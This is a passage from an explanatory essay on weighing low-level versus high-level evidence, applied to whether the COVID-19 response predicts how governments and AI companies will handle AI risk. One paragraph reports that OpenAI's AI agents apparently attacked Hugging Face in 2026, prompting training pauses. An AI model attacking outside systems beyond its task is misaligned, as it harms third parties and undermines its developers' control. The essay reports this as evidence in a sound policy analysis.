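Flyvbjerg also denies that case studies are especially prone to confirm what the researcher already believes. Lukka, Wirén and Rosendahl (2019), in *TSElosophers meeting 18 October 2019*, call his answer "blatantly wrong". They think the risk is particularly high in case studies because researchers often spend a long time in close contact with the people they study. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing down, before they open the files, which findings would count as a failed hoop test.

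### If a few people decide the outcome

A broad outcome sometimes depends on the choices of very few people. Suppose a committee of five will decide by majority whether a country approves a new technology, and each member is equally likely to vote either way. Learning that one member will vote in favour raises the probability of approval from 50% to 69%, because only two of the other four then have to agree. In a referendum with 1,000,001 such voters, learning that one of them will vote in favour raises it only to about 50.04%.

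Nina Tannenwald, whose study of the "nuclear taboo" Collier uses as an example, argues that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 created a taboo that influenced later American decisions not to use them. A small number of leaders and advisers made those decisions, so official documents, memoirs and biographies are direct evidence of their reasons. Opinion polls could show that the public felt horror, but not whether that horror affected a decision.

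The people who seem to decide may not really have a choice. If any other president would have faced the same pressure from voters and allies and given in to it, that pressure explains the outcome better than one president's diary does.

### If no high-level case has occurred yet

A record without disasters can be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth in 1986. According to Casper and colleagues, the earlier successes were one reason people neglected safety warnings. With a uniform prior, nine successes in a row leave a 1 in 11 chance of failure on the next flight. A 90% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 26%, which is too wide to be much use.

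Evidence about the parts would have been more useful. The warnings were about rubber seals in the booster rockets, which worked worse in the cold. Suppose tests had shown that the seals failed 20% of the time in freezing weather and 0.1% of the time in warm weather, and that half of these failures would destroy the shuttle. The risk from the seals would then be 10% for a cold launch and 0.05% for a warm one. Nobody could have found that difference from the nine earlier missions alone.

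This is an example of modelling a high-level event from low-level data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommends a similarly broad view of evidence, which includes harms that have already occurred, models, simulations, comparisons with other cases, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. But a model built from low-level data covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of. If the estimates for the seals are right, they give a minimum for the total risk, since something else could also destroy the shuttle.

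### A few very large causes

Individual cases are also worth studying because a few of them may account for most of the total. A forum post by tailcalled (2024), in *[LDSL#0] Some epistemological conundrums*, introduces a series called "Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals", which argues that outcomes often come from a few very large causes and many negligible ones. The series uses this to defend three habits that look like mistakes: demanding an explanation for an outlier when statisticians would treat it as the part their model can't explain, reading about terrorist attacks more than heart disease, and wanting to know "the" cause of an event that had many.

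A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when the quantity is the product of many independent factors. Suppose the agency and its partners made 10,000 blunders during the pandemic, and the cost of a blunder was lognormal with a median of $10,000 and a log standard deviation of 2. Moving up or down one standard deviation then multiplies or divides the cost by e², or about 7.4.

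We can find the worst blunders' share of the total cost by weighting each blunder by its cost. On the logarithmic scale, this moves the bell curve up by two standard deviations without changing its shape. The worst 1% of blunders start 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the original curve. That point is only 0.33 standard deviations above the centre of the new curve, so the worst 1% account for the area beyond it, which is about 37% of the total cost.

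The expected total cost of the blunders is about $739 million. The worst 100 cost about $275 million, and the cheapest 5,000 cost about $17 million. The average is about $74,000, but 84% of blunders cost less than that. Someone who wants to reduce the total should start with the files on the worst 100, because halving their cost would save about 16 times as much as halving the cost of the cheapest 5,000.

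The conclusion depends heavily on the log standard deviation:

| Log standard deviation | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom half | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 31% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.1% | 90 |

By comparison, the tallest 1% of men account for only about 1.1% of men's total height, so researchers can learn about height in general without studying them.

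Random samples work badly for totals like this. More than a third of samples of 100 blunders would contain none from the worst 1%, and those samples would, on average, underestimate the average cost by about 37%. A statistical analysis can also draw attention to the wrong cause. Imagine an engineer who studies how long a website takes to answer requests and analyses the logarithms of the times, which have a standard deviation of 2. One fault makes 10,000 requests take 20% longer, and another makes a single request take 20,000 times longer. The effect of a fault, measured in standard errors, is

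ln(1 + proportional increase) × √(number of requests) / 2

This gives 9.1 for the common fault and 5.0 for the rare one. But if requests normally take the same time, the rare fault has caused ten times as much delay. An engineer who searched thousands of groups for differences would find many trivial faults before the important one. Listing the longest delays and tracing each to its cause would be better. That requires complete records, because a random sample would probably leave out the one request that matters.

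Readers of tailcalled's post raised several objections. Noosphere89 quoted Branwen's argument that in a world of billions, people can learn nothing about everyone else from extreme anecdotes, but made an exception for lognormal and similar quantities, where outliers contain most of what people care about. Morpheus agreed with about half of the views that the post questions. After reading more of the series, Morpheus said that it had mostly explained which tools not to use, and could not recall a case in which it had helped to choose a better one. Michael Roe suggested that unstructured observation is useful at the beginning, before anyone knows which hypotheses to test. tailcalled asked in reply how an observer would know which of the many details matter, and also warned that the whole account might be wrong.

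Branwen's argument and tailcalled's are compatible because they answer different questions. The worst blunder in a pandemic is poor evidence about how competent most officials are, but it may account for much of the damage. Studying the largest cases makes sense if the question is about a total and the records show that a few cases dominate it. A simple check is to remove the largest 1% and see how far the total falls. This requires reasonably complete records of the large cases, and somebody has to verify that those records are not typing errors. Averages over many cases are more useful if the question is about how often something happens or what is typical, or if many small effects add up to the outcome.

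Even when a few cases dominate, explaining them may not help predict the next one, because its cause could be completely different. The woman could also combine the large cases with a sample, by reading all of the 100 worst files and a random 200 of the other 9,900. Multiplying the total for those 200 by 49.5 and adding the total for the worst 100 would give her a good estimate of the whole cost, and she would also have a detailed account of the largest part of it.

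### Acting on weak evidence

People also disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. During the debate over a Californian AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They also recommended studying marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

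Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. Researchers can measure some harms much more easily than others, and a new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries have also delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

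Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register powerful systems or report incidents. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce evidence.

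The two groups therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, better monitoring and perhaps a registry of capable models, and they reserve their high standard for highly committal policies. The groups disagree more about urgency. Casper and colleagues consider some of the other group's proposals too vague, and worry that others could use similar arguments to excuse delay.

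Much of this dispute is easier to settle if we separate the strength of the evidence from the amount of evidence that an action needs. A likelihood ratio measures how strong evidence is, and it doesn't depend on what anyone plans to do. The probability at which an action becomes worthwhile depends on its costs and benefits:

minimum probability = cost of the action / benefit if the danger is real

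Suppose a ban on some use of AI would cost 300 units and prevent 600 units of harm if the danger is real. An outside audit would cost 15 and prevent 300. A register of AI systems would cost 1 and prevent no harm by itself, but would reveal in time whether the danger is real. The government could then impose the ban only if it was needed, in which case the ban would have a net benefit of 300.

| Action | Cost | Benefit if the danger is real | Minimum probability |
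|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 1 | 300 | 0.33% |
| Audit | 15 | 300 | 5% |
| Ban | 300 | 600 | 50% |

Suppose an official thinks there is a 4% chance that the danger is real, and then hears an anecdote with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The probability rises to 5.9%, which is enough to justify the audit but far too low for the ban. The register was already worthwhile at 4%. The anecdote is equally weak evidence in all three rows, but an opponent of the register may be right that the anecdote proves nothing and still be wrong to oppose the register. A greater harm would lower the minimum probability needed to justify the ban, but it wouldn't make the anecdote stronger evidence.

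The result for the register depends on the assumption that it would reveal the danger in time. If there were only a 10% chance of that, the minimum probability would be 3.3%. Casper and colleagues regard the extra paperwork as practically negligible, but critics could object that it burdens developers or leads to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do much of this, and that evidence is working as it should if it persuades a democratic government to go further. This is a good answer if the reports are informative, but it doesn't show that every reporting rule is justified.

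Agreeing on a response before the evidence arrives can also help. Bommasani and colleagues propose a blueprint that matches possible developments, such as a capability or harm, with policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares this to the "if-then commitments" that several AI organisations have promoted, under which a specific capability triggers specific protections. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a test detects it. The result of such a test is low-level evidence, but it can come before any harm to society.

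### Choosing what to analyse

Given a question and a dataset, someone can choose between low-level data, high-level data and a model of both as follows:

1. **Decide what the answer is about.** If it is about one person or decision, or about how something happened in one case, analyse that case in detail.
2. **If the question is whether something can ever happen, look for one case and verify it.** If none turns up, ask how likely the search was to find one.
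3. **If a few people will settle the outcome, study them.** Their own plans and incentives are better evidence than an average over everybody else.
4. **If the question is about a total, find out how much of it comes from the largest 1% of cases.** If it is a large share, study those cases individually and take a random sample of the rest.
5. **If the question is about what usually happens across societies or events, count the independent high-level cases.** If there are enough to settle the decision at hand, analyse those.
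6. **If there are too few, model both levels.** Use low-level data to estimate each step towards the outcome, and check the result against whatever high-level cases exist.
7. **If nobody can estimate an important step, try a range of values for it.** If the decision changes within that range, the dataset can't settle it, and the next thing to collect is evidence about that step.

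## A worked case: from the COVID-19 response to society's response to AI

Since the first months of COVID-19, people who work on the risks of AI have had an argument much like the woman's, about whether the pandemic response showed how societies would handle dangerous AI. They have used evidence at very different levels, from one agency's rules about tests to the records of dozens of countries. By 2026 there was also direct evidence of how governments and companies respond to AI.

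Some of them wanted to know whether humanity would survive, and others whether governments would behave sensibly after a frightening incident. A question that covers most of what they cared about is whether the governments and companies that control the most capable AI will act on warnings early enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### The argument from the pandemic

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made the pessimistic argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She argues that the pandemic offered the same three advantages as a slow takeoff would, and that most of the world's institutions wasted them. In a slow takeoff, AI changes the world gradually. By one definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This sounds safer than a sudden change because institutions could learn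 from weaker AI, notice warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem.

Governments failed to adapt the lessons of earlier epidemics such as SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare to test people. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as no worse than flu, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI and concludes that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one.

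Krakovna's later examples were mixed. Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to those they have already faced.

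The pandemic changed the pessimists' beliefs only a little. Krakovna called it a minor update. Wei Dai, a commenter who agreed with Krakovna, was already pessimistic and mostly learned details of how institutions fail. Small changes are reasonable after one event. But as with the aunt's vaccine, a pessimist who would have dismissed a good response as irrelevant to AI cannot count the bad one as evidence.

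### Shah's three disanalogies

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised Krakovna's post in his newsletter, agreed that the world could have handled the pandemic better. But he gave three reasons why AI might go differently:

- The pandemic brought new problems. In earlier epidemics, for example, a country that ran out of masks could buy them from one without the disease. With AI, Shah expects the underlying causes of misalignment (systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) to stay much the same as the systems grow more powerful, so people can work on them early.
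- Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but a slow takeoff should leave several years.
- With AI, people hope to learn from the failures of weak systems and prevent the failures of strong ones. The equivalent for COVID-19 would have been to prepare for an unknown pandemic before it started. Shah did not know whether there were preparations that would have looked worth their cost at the time.

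He saw a drawback in the second difference, since warning signs may not lead to quick decisions without a moment of crisis. Krakovna doubted the first and third. She thought governments could easily have foreseen the shortage of protective equipment, and that people can prevent some pandemics by having less contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer.

A commenter, Raemon, disputed the first difference by listing failures that had little to do with novelty. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had hampered efforts to expand testing. Hospitals had not started reusing protective equipment, though they would clearly have to within a month. Everyone had waited three weeks to declare lockdowns after simple arithmetic showed they were necessary, and health authorities had made misleading statements. Shah accepted that these failures counted against his first point but not the other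 two, and edited his comment to say so.

He conceded the right amount. A list of well-understood problems that institutions failed to solve is direct evidence about whether novelty explains the bad response to the pandemic. But it contains almost no information about how many years people will have to make decisions about AI, or whether they can prevent its failures instead of reacting to them.

### What a more abstract description costs

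Raemon then tried to apply the failures to AI. The FDA will not be involved with AI, but Raemon said this mattered less at a higher "level of abstraction". Some other regulator, or a department inside an AI company, could have the same impulse to justify its existence by using the one tool it knows how to use. Shah answered that this did not match his impression of people who work on AI governance. He was also reluctant to believe any theory in which small groups working full time on a problem are hugely irrational by their own standards. Raemon admitted that the description had not been very fair to the FDA.

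Describing the failure more abstractly makes it more relevant to AI but weakens the evidence for it. "The FDA hampered testing" is a claim about one agency in one year. "Regulators use the tool they have in order to justify their jobs" would apply to AI, but the FDA is only one example of this tendency, which should also appear in other countries. Raemon had said earlier in the exchange that some countries seemed to be doing fine. If so, either their regulators lacked the tendency or it did not stop those countries from responding well. Someone could test the abstract claim by looking at the agency that approved COVID-19 tests in each of 24 countries and counting how many delayed a test that worked.

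In a separate discussion, another commenter similarly objected that the failure of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was a single data point in a very large system. The commenter preferred a model in which governments are competent at some things but not others, and cited reports that Israel's intelligence service had obtained protective equipment from hostile countries. That is also one act by one agency, so it is equally weak evidence of competence.

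People can also disagree about whether an act was a blunder. In 2021, Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine because of a possible link to blood clots, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the countries that did this ludicrously stupid. One of his readers repeated the criticism to better-informed people and was embarrassed by their answers. Danish officials had calculated that the country would lose little by switching, because it had few deaths from the virus and plenty of other vaccines. Another reader replied that suspensions had spread across Europe and that vaccination had dipped. The decision may therefore have been sensible for Denmark and harmful for Europe, and someone who counts blunders has to decide first whether to judge its effect on Denmark or on Europe.

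### Does the closest test have to count?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, gave the pandemic far more weight. In 2021 he advised people worried about AI to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. One possible aim was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make viruses more dangerous. He expected this to be much easier than regulating AI, because the research has few supporters and little funding, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. In 2022 he judged that those who tried had achieved almost nothing, despite a valiant effort.

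Critics answered that COVID-19 was just one example. They also listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, sometimes before any disaster, such as the response to the Year 2000 computer bug and the American programme to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares replied that there would probably be no other test as similar to AI as COVID-19, so people should learn what they can from it and rely less on governments.

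It is true that people should use the best evidence they have, but the best evidence can still be weak. The formula for close and distant cases shows when one close case is better than several distant ones. Suppose that crises of one kind have a variance of 1 and, generously, that COVID-19 is of exactly the same kind as AI. As an estimate of how societies handle such crises, it has an error variance of 1. Six less similar cases have the following error variances:

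0.25 + 1/6 = 0.42 if their average differs from the right one by half a standard deviation

1 + 1/6 = 1.17 if it differs by a full standard deviation

The six are much better in the first case and slightly worse in the second. Even in the second case, combining them with the pandemic reduces the error variance to 0.54, about half the variance with the pandemic alone. The defender can fairly say that COVID-19 deserves more weight than any other single case, but that doesn't make it a substitute for the others.

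Soares also tested a narrower variable than the one in question, which was whether a particular group of advocates could get governments to behave much better than usual. Governments can act well or badly whether or not they listen to new advocates, and these had started working on pandemic policy only a few years before. One reported that Congress had removed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a bill, partly because nobody had built public support for the money. Another, who had worked in Britain, had found policy easy to influence.

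### Strong reactions that forecasters missed

Forecasters also made pessimistic predictions about the pandemic itself, and some of them turned out wrong. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 post, collects examples. ("X-risks" are existential risks, such as human extinction.) The economist Robin Hanson wrote in March that countries that copied only a few surface features of China's policy should not have high hopes. Two months later, countries from New Zealand to Germany had copied parts of the policy and initially suppressed the virus. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected.

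The post explains this by arguing that governments and individuals tend to react to immediate danger more strongly than pessimists expect, although they plan badly and relax once the danger recedes. The main evidence is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Without precautions, R was 3 to 4, and at an R of 3, ten rounds of infection would turn one case into about 59,000. In places without a coordinated response, such as the United States, R stayed close to 1, where cases neither rise nor fall. That would be a strange coincidence unless people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell. European lockdowns brought R down to 0.6 to 0.8, and Wuhan reached 0.4, so planning still reduced the spread further than this automatic reaction did.

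Some of the failed forecasts were mistakes about the virus more than about people. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai predicted that half the world would be infected and 190 million to 760 million people would die. With a world population of 7.8 billion, that implies that 5% to 20% of infected people would die. According to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, the fatality rate would have been about 2% even if hospitals had been unable to cope. At that rate, infecting half the world would have caused 78 million deaths, so most of the gap between his lower figure and the actual toll could be due to his overestimate of the fatality rate rather than to how people behaved. The post acknowledges this, but adds that it does not excuse the forecasts of which measures governments would take or how many people would become infected.

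"Responding well" therefore covers at least two variables: preparing for a danger and reacting once it is visible. The pandemic is evidence of widespread failure to prepare and of more success than expected in reacting. The failed forecasts do not refute Krakovna's argument, which is mainly about preparation, but they do count against the claim that the pandemic proved societies cannot act under pressure.

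The two variables matter differently depending on the kind of danger AI presents. During the pandemic, people could check case numbers every day and adjust. A commenter called Matthew expected AI to be similarly obvious, because it would do a lot of important economic work before it became dangerous. Krakovna agreed that people would notice the economic effects but doubted that they would infer the danger. Someone with a robot at home might say that it was not trying to take over the world and conclude that the warnings were overblown. If a catastrophe occurred without a run of smaller accidents first, a strong reaction to visible danger would come too late.

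### Differences between countries

Rosental (2020) compared how well 24 countries, mostly in Western Europe, had responded to the pandemic, whereas most of these arguments treat it as one event with one result. He recalculated death rates to allow for differences in population, as a fair comparison of Sweden and Costa Rica must. He also separated what authorities and the public did when the virus arrived from earlier spending on health and hospitals, which is close to the distinction between reacting and preparing.

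Such differences matter to a common explanation of the American response, which people in these debates call "civilizational inadequacy". One commenter objected that human civilisation exists in every country, so it cannot explain why the United States did worse than others. Another replied that the phrase referred to one civilisation in particular. The objector answered that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others use it more broadly and rely on it to predict how humanity will handle AI. A claim about America alone could not support that prediction.

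The objector is right that something every country shared cannot explain why their results differed. The broad claim could still be true of the average, since most governments prepared badly, though some did less badly. But anyone who makes that claim has to compare the average with what was possible, and the obvious standard is the countries that did best.

One commenter argued that a bad early response to COVID-19 was not inevitable, and that one well-informed adviser at the right moment might have been enough to improve it. The commenter thought that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had done mostly sensible things early on, and estimated that a good early response was one to two standard deviations better than the median one. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, about 16% of countries would be at least one standard deviation better than the median, and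 about 2% at least two. In a group of 24 countries, that is about four countries at one standard deviation or, on average, half a country at two.

The reply was that some countries may have done well because they had been through SARS, and nobody has had a comparable experience with AI. Masks and closed borders are also a small burden compared with the measures that AI might require, and a virus does not plan against the people fighting it, as an AI might. The first commenter answered that governments could respond faster to AI because it might threaten governments themselves, which COVID-19 hardly did.

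Whether variation helps or hurts also depends on how individual results combine. New Zealand could protect its own people while other countries failed, but one careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe that crosses borders. Suppose there are five leading developers, and each independently has a 30% chance of acting responsibly. If one careful developer can protect everybody, the relevant probability is that at least one acts responsibly, which is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If one careless developer can harm everybody, the relevant probability is that all five act responsibly, which is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

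The 24 countries are also not 24 independent tests of how societies handle crises. They faced the same virus in the same months, and they copied one another. They would count as 4.3 independent cases if the correlation between their results were 0.2, and as 1.9 if it were 0.5.

### Earlier dangerous technologies

Cases independent of COVID-19 have to come from other dangers. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several ways to slow a technology, including halting a whole category of work until people can be strongly confident it is safe. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The work resumed after they agreed on safeguards at a conference in California in 1975.

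Soares's critics had a longer list, which also included asteroid tracking and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. These cases usefully cover several decades and different kinds of danger. But the critics chose them to show that governments can act, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often governments do act. Soares could have answered with the research on dangerous viruses that governments continued to fund. A fairer list would start from a rule, such as including every technology that scientists publicly warned could kill a million people, and then record how governments responded to each.

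Restraint may also have been easier with nuclear weapons for reasons that do not apply to AI. Yudkowsky points out that not every country can mine uranium, few could build the centrifuges to enrich it, and the great powers all wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. More capable AI makes money, unlike a bigger bomb, and anyone can copy software. Nuclear weapons are a real example of restraint, but much of that restraint may be due to features of uranium rather than the competence of governments.

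### How governments, companies and the public respond to AI

The most relevant evidence is what people have done about AI. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models from August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Developers of high-risk systems now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026. Some of the Act's main duties will therefore take effect about seven years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

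In the United States, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the signatures are much weaker evidence than an auditor's critical report would be, especially if the company then acted on the report.

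AI companies have also paused some of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, another developer, halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

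These pauses cost the companies time and money, which makes them better evidence than promises. But a company can only pause in response to an incident if it has had one. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a 90% chance of pausing after it, while a careless company has a 60% chance of an incident and a 40% chance of pausing. The probability of both an incident and a pause is

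0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the careful company

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the careless one

The incident alone has a likelihood ratio for carefulness of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The decision to pause multiplies that by 2.25, so the ratio for the whole episode is 0.18/0.24, or 0.75, which counts slightly against the company. Optimists who mention only the pause and pessimists who mention only the incident each leave out half of the evidence.

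Companies can also make future pauses less likely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That summer's pauses show how companies respond to their own incidents, and the policy change suggests that they may do less when a rival is close.

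The public has become more worried, though not steadily. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew's earlier figures were 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT introduced millions of people to AI, and concern then levelled off while the systems kept improving. People seem to have reacted to something newly visible, as they did in the pandemic. These surveys measure how people feel, which does not necessarily affect what governments do.

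These events are stronger evidence than a senator confusing a chatbot with a search engine at a hearing. Congress has 535 members, so somebody will make such a remark in almost any year, however competent the rest are. Like one blunder among thousands of decisions, the remark is almost no evidence about the institution. A law is better evidence because it needs the votes of most members and is something the institution did. A company's apology is little better as evidence than the senator's remark, because companies that report their mistakes have more to apologise for than companies that hide them, and a company that apologises may not change anything.

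### Sorting the evidence by level

The table lists the evidence from the whole dispute, from the lowest level to the highest, with the direct evidence in the last row. The counts of independent cases are rough and apply to the question of how societies will handle AI.

| Evidence | Independent cases | Main alternative explanation | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency's act, such as hampering tests | Less than one | The agency's rules suited normal times, or the act was reasonable on the facts available | Pessimists, by almost nothing |
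| One country's pandemic record | One | Features of the virus or of that country's politics | Pessimists, for the United States |
| Many countries' pandemic records | About two to four | Experience of SARS, geography and population | Pessimists on preparation, optimists on reaction |
| Past responses to dangerous technologies | Perhaps six, chosen by hand | The technologies were hard to make or unprofitable to develop | Optimists, slightly |
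| Direct responses to AI | About five at most | The responses follow a few incidents and may not last | Neither side clearly |

The agency's act comes first because it is the weakest evidence, for the reasons illustrated by the woman's chain of probabilities. It is also the kind of evidence that people in the dispute found easiest to cite. Removing it from the table would require almost no change to the conclusions.

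Krakovna claimed only that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve, and this conclusion holds up fairly well because it is modest. Most countries failed to prepare for a danger that experts had warned them about, and the long delay between the AI Act's proposal and the date some of its duties take effect suggests that laws may be slow for AI too. The stronger claim that institutions will fail because they failed in the pandemic does not hold up, because countries differed too much and many reacted more strongly than the pessimists had expected.

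The optimists' case also holds only in part. Shah himself already considered his first point weak. His second point, that AI will leave years for decisions, looks better for companies, which paused within weeks, than for legislatures. The events of 2026 are a first real test of his third point, that people will learn from the failures of weaker systems. The companies did respond to such failures, but it is not yet clear whether they have removed the causes, and OpenAI had to stop training again only weeks after restarting.

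The table is not enough to make anyone nearly certain. Even if the five rows were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the same direction, they would raise a probability of 50% only to 88%. The actual evidence is weaker, because the first three rows concern the same pandemic and the rows do not all point in the same direction. Someone who is very confident either way must have other reasons, such as a view of how difficult it is to make AI safe. Shah, for example, was optimistic partly because he thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if making it safe turned out to be impossible.

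The direct evidence deserves the most weight, but there is very little of it. The list above contains nine actions by governments and companies. Eight of them fall into three groups: two European measures, two state laws, and four actions that followed the incidents of 2026 (three pauses and the accord). With a guessed correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, the formula for effective sample size gives

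1.33 + 1.33 + 1.6 = 4.3

Anthropic's policy change adds at most one more. Even a count of about five is probably too high, because legislators copy one another and the same few companies appear throughout. The events are also recent. As of early October 2026, the New York law had not taken effect, the accord was days old, and OpenAI had not said that it had the safeguards it needed to resume training.

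They are also responses to AI that had not yet caused a catastrophe. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, early success may be a poor guide to later success, as it was for the patient who took increasing doses of an untested drug. Early failure may also be a poor guide, since society responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus.

People on both sides can still write down their predictions now, so that better evidence can test them later. A pessimist might predict that the Commission will fine no AI developer before 2029, that fewer than half of the accord's signatories will let an outside auditor publish a critical report, and that companies will resume paused training before outsiders have checked the new safeguards. An optimist should expect the opposite of at least some of these, and each prediction will be easier to check than whether society is competent.
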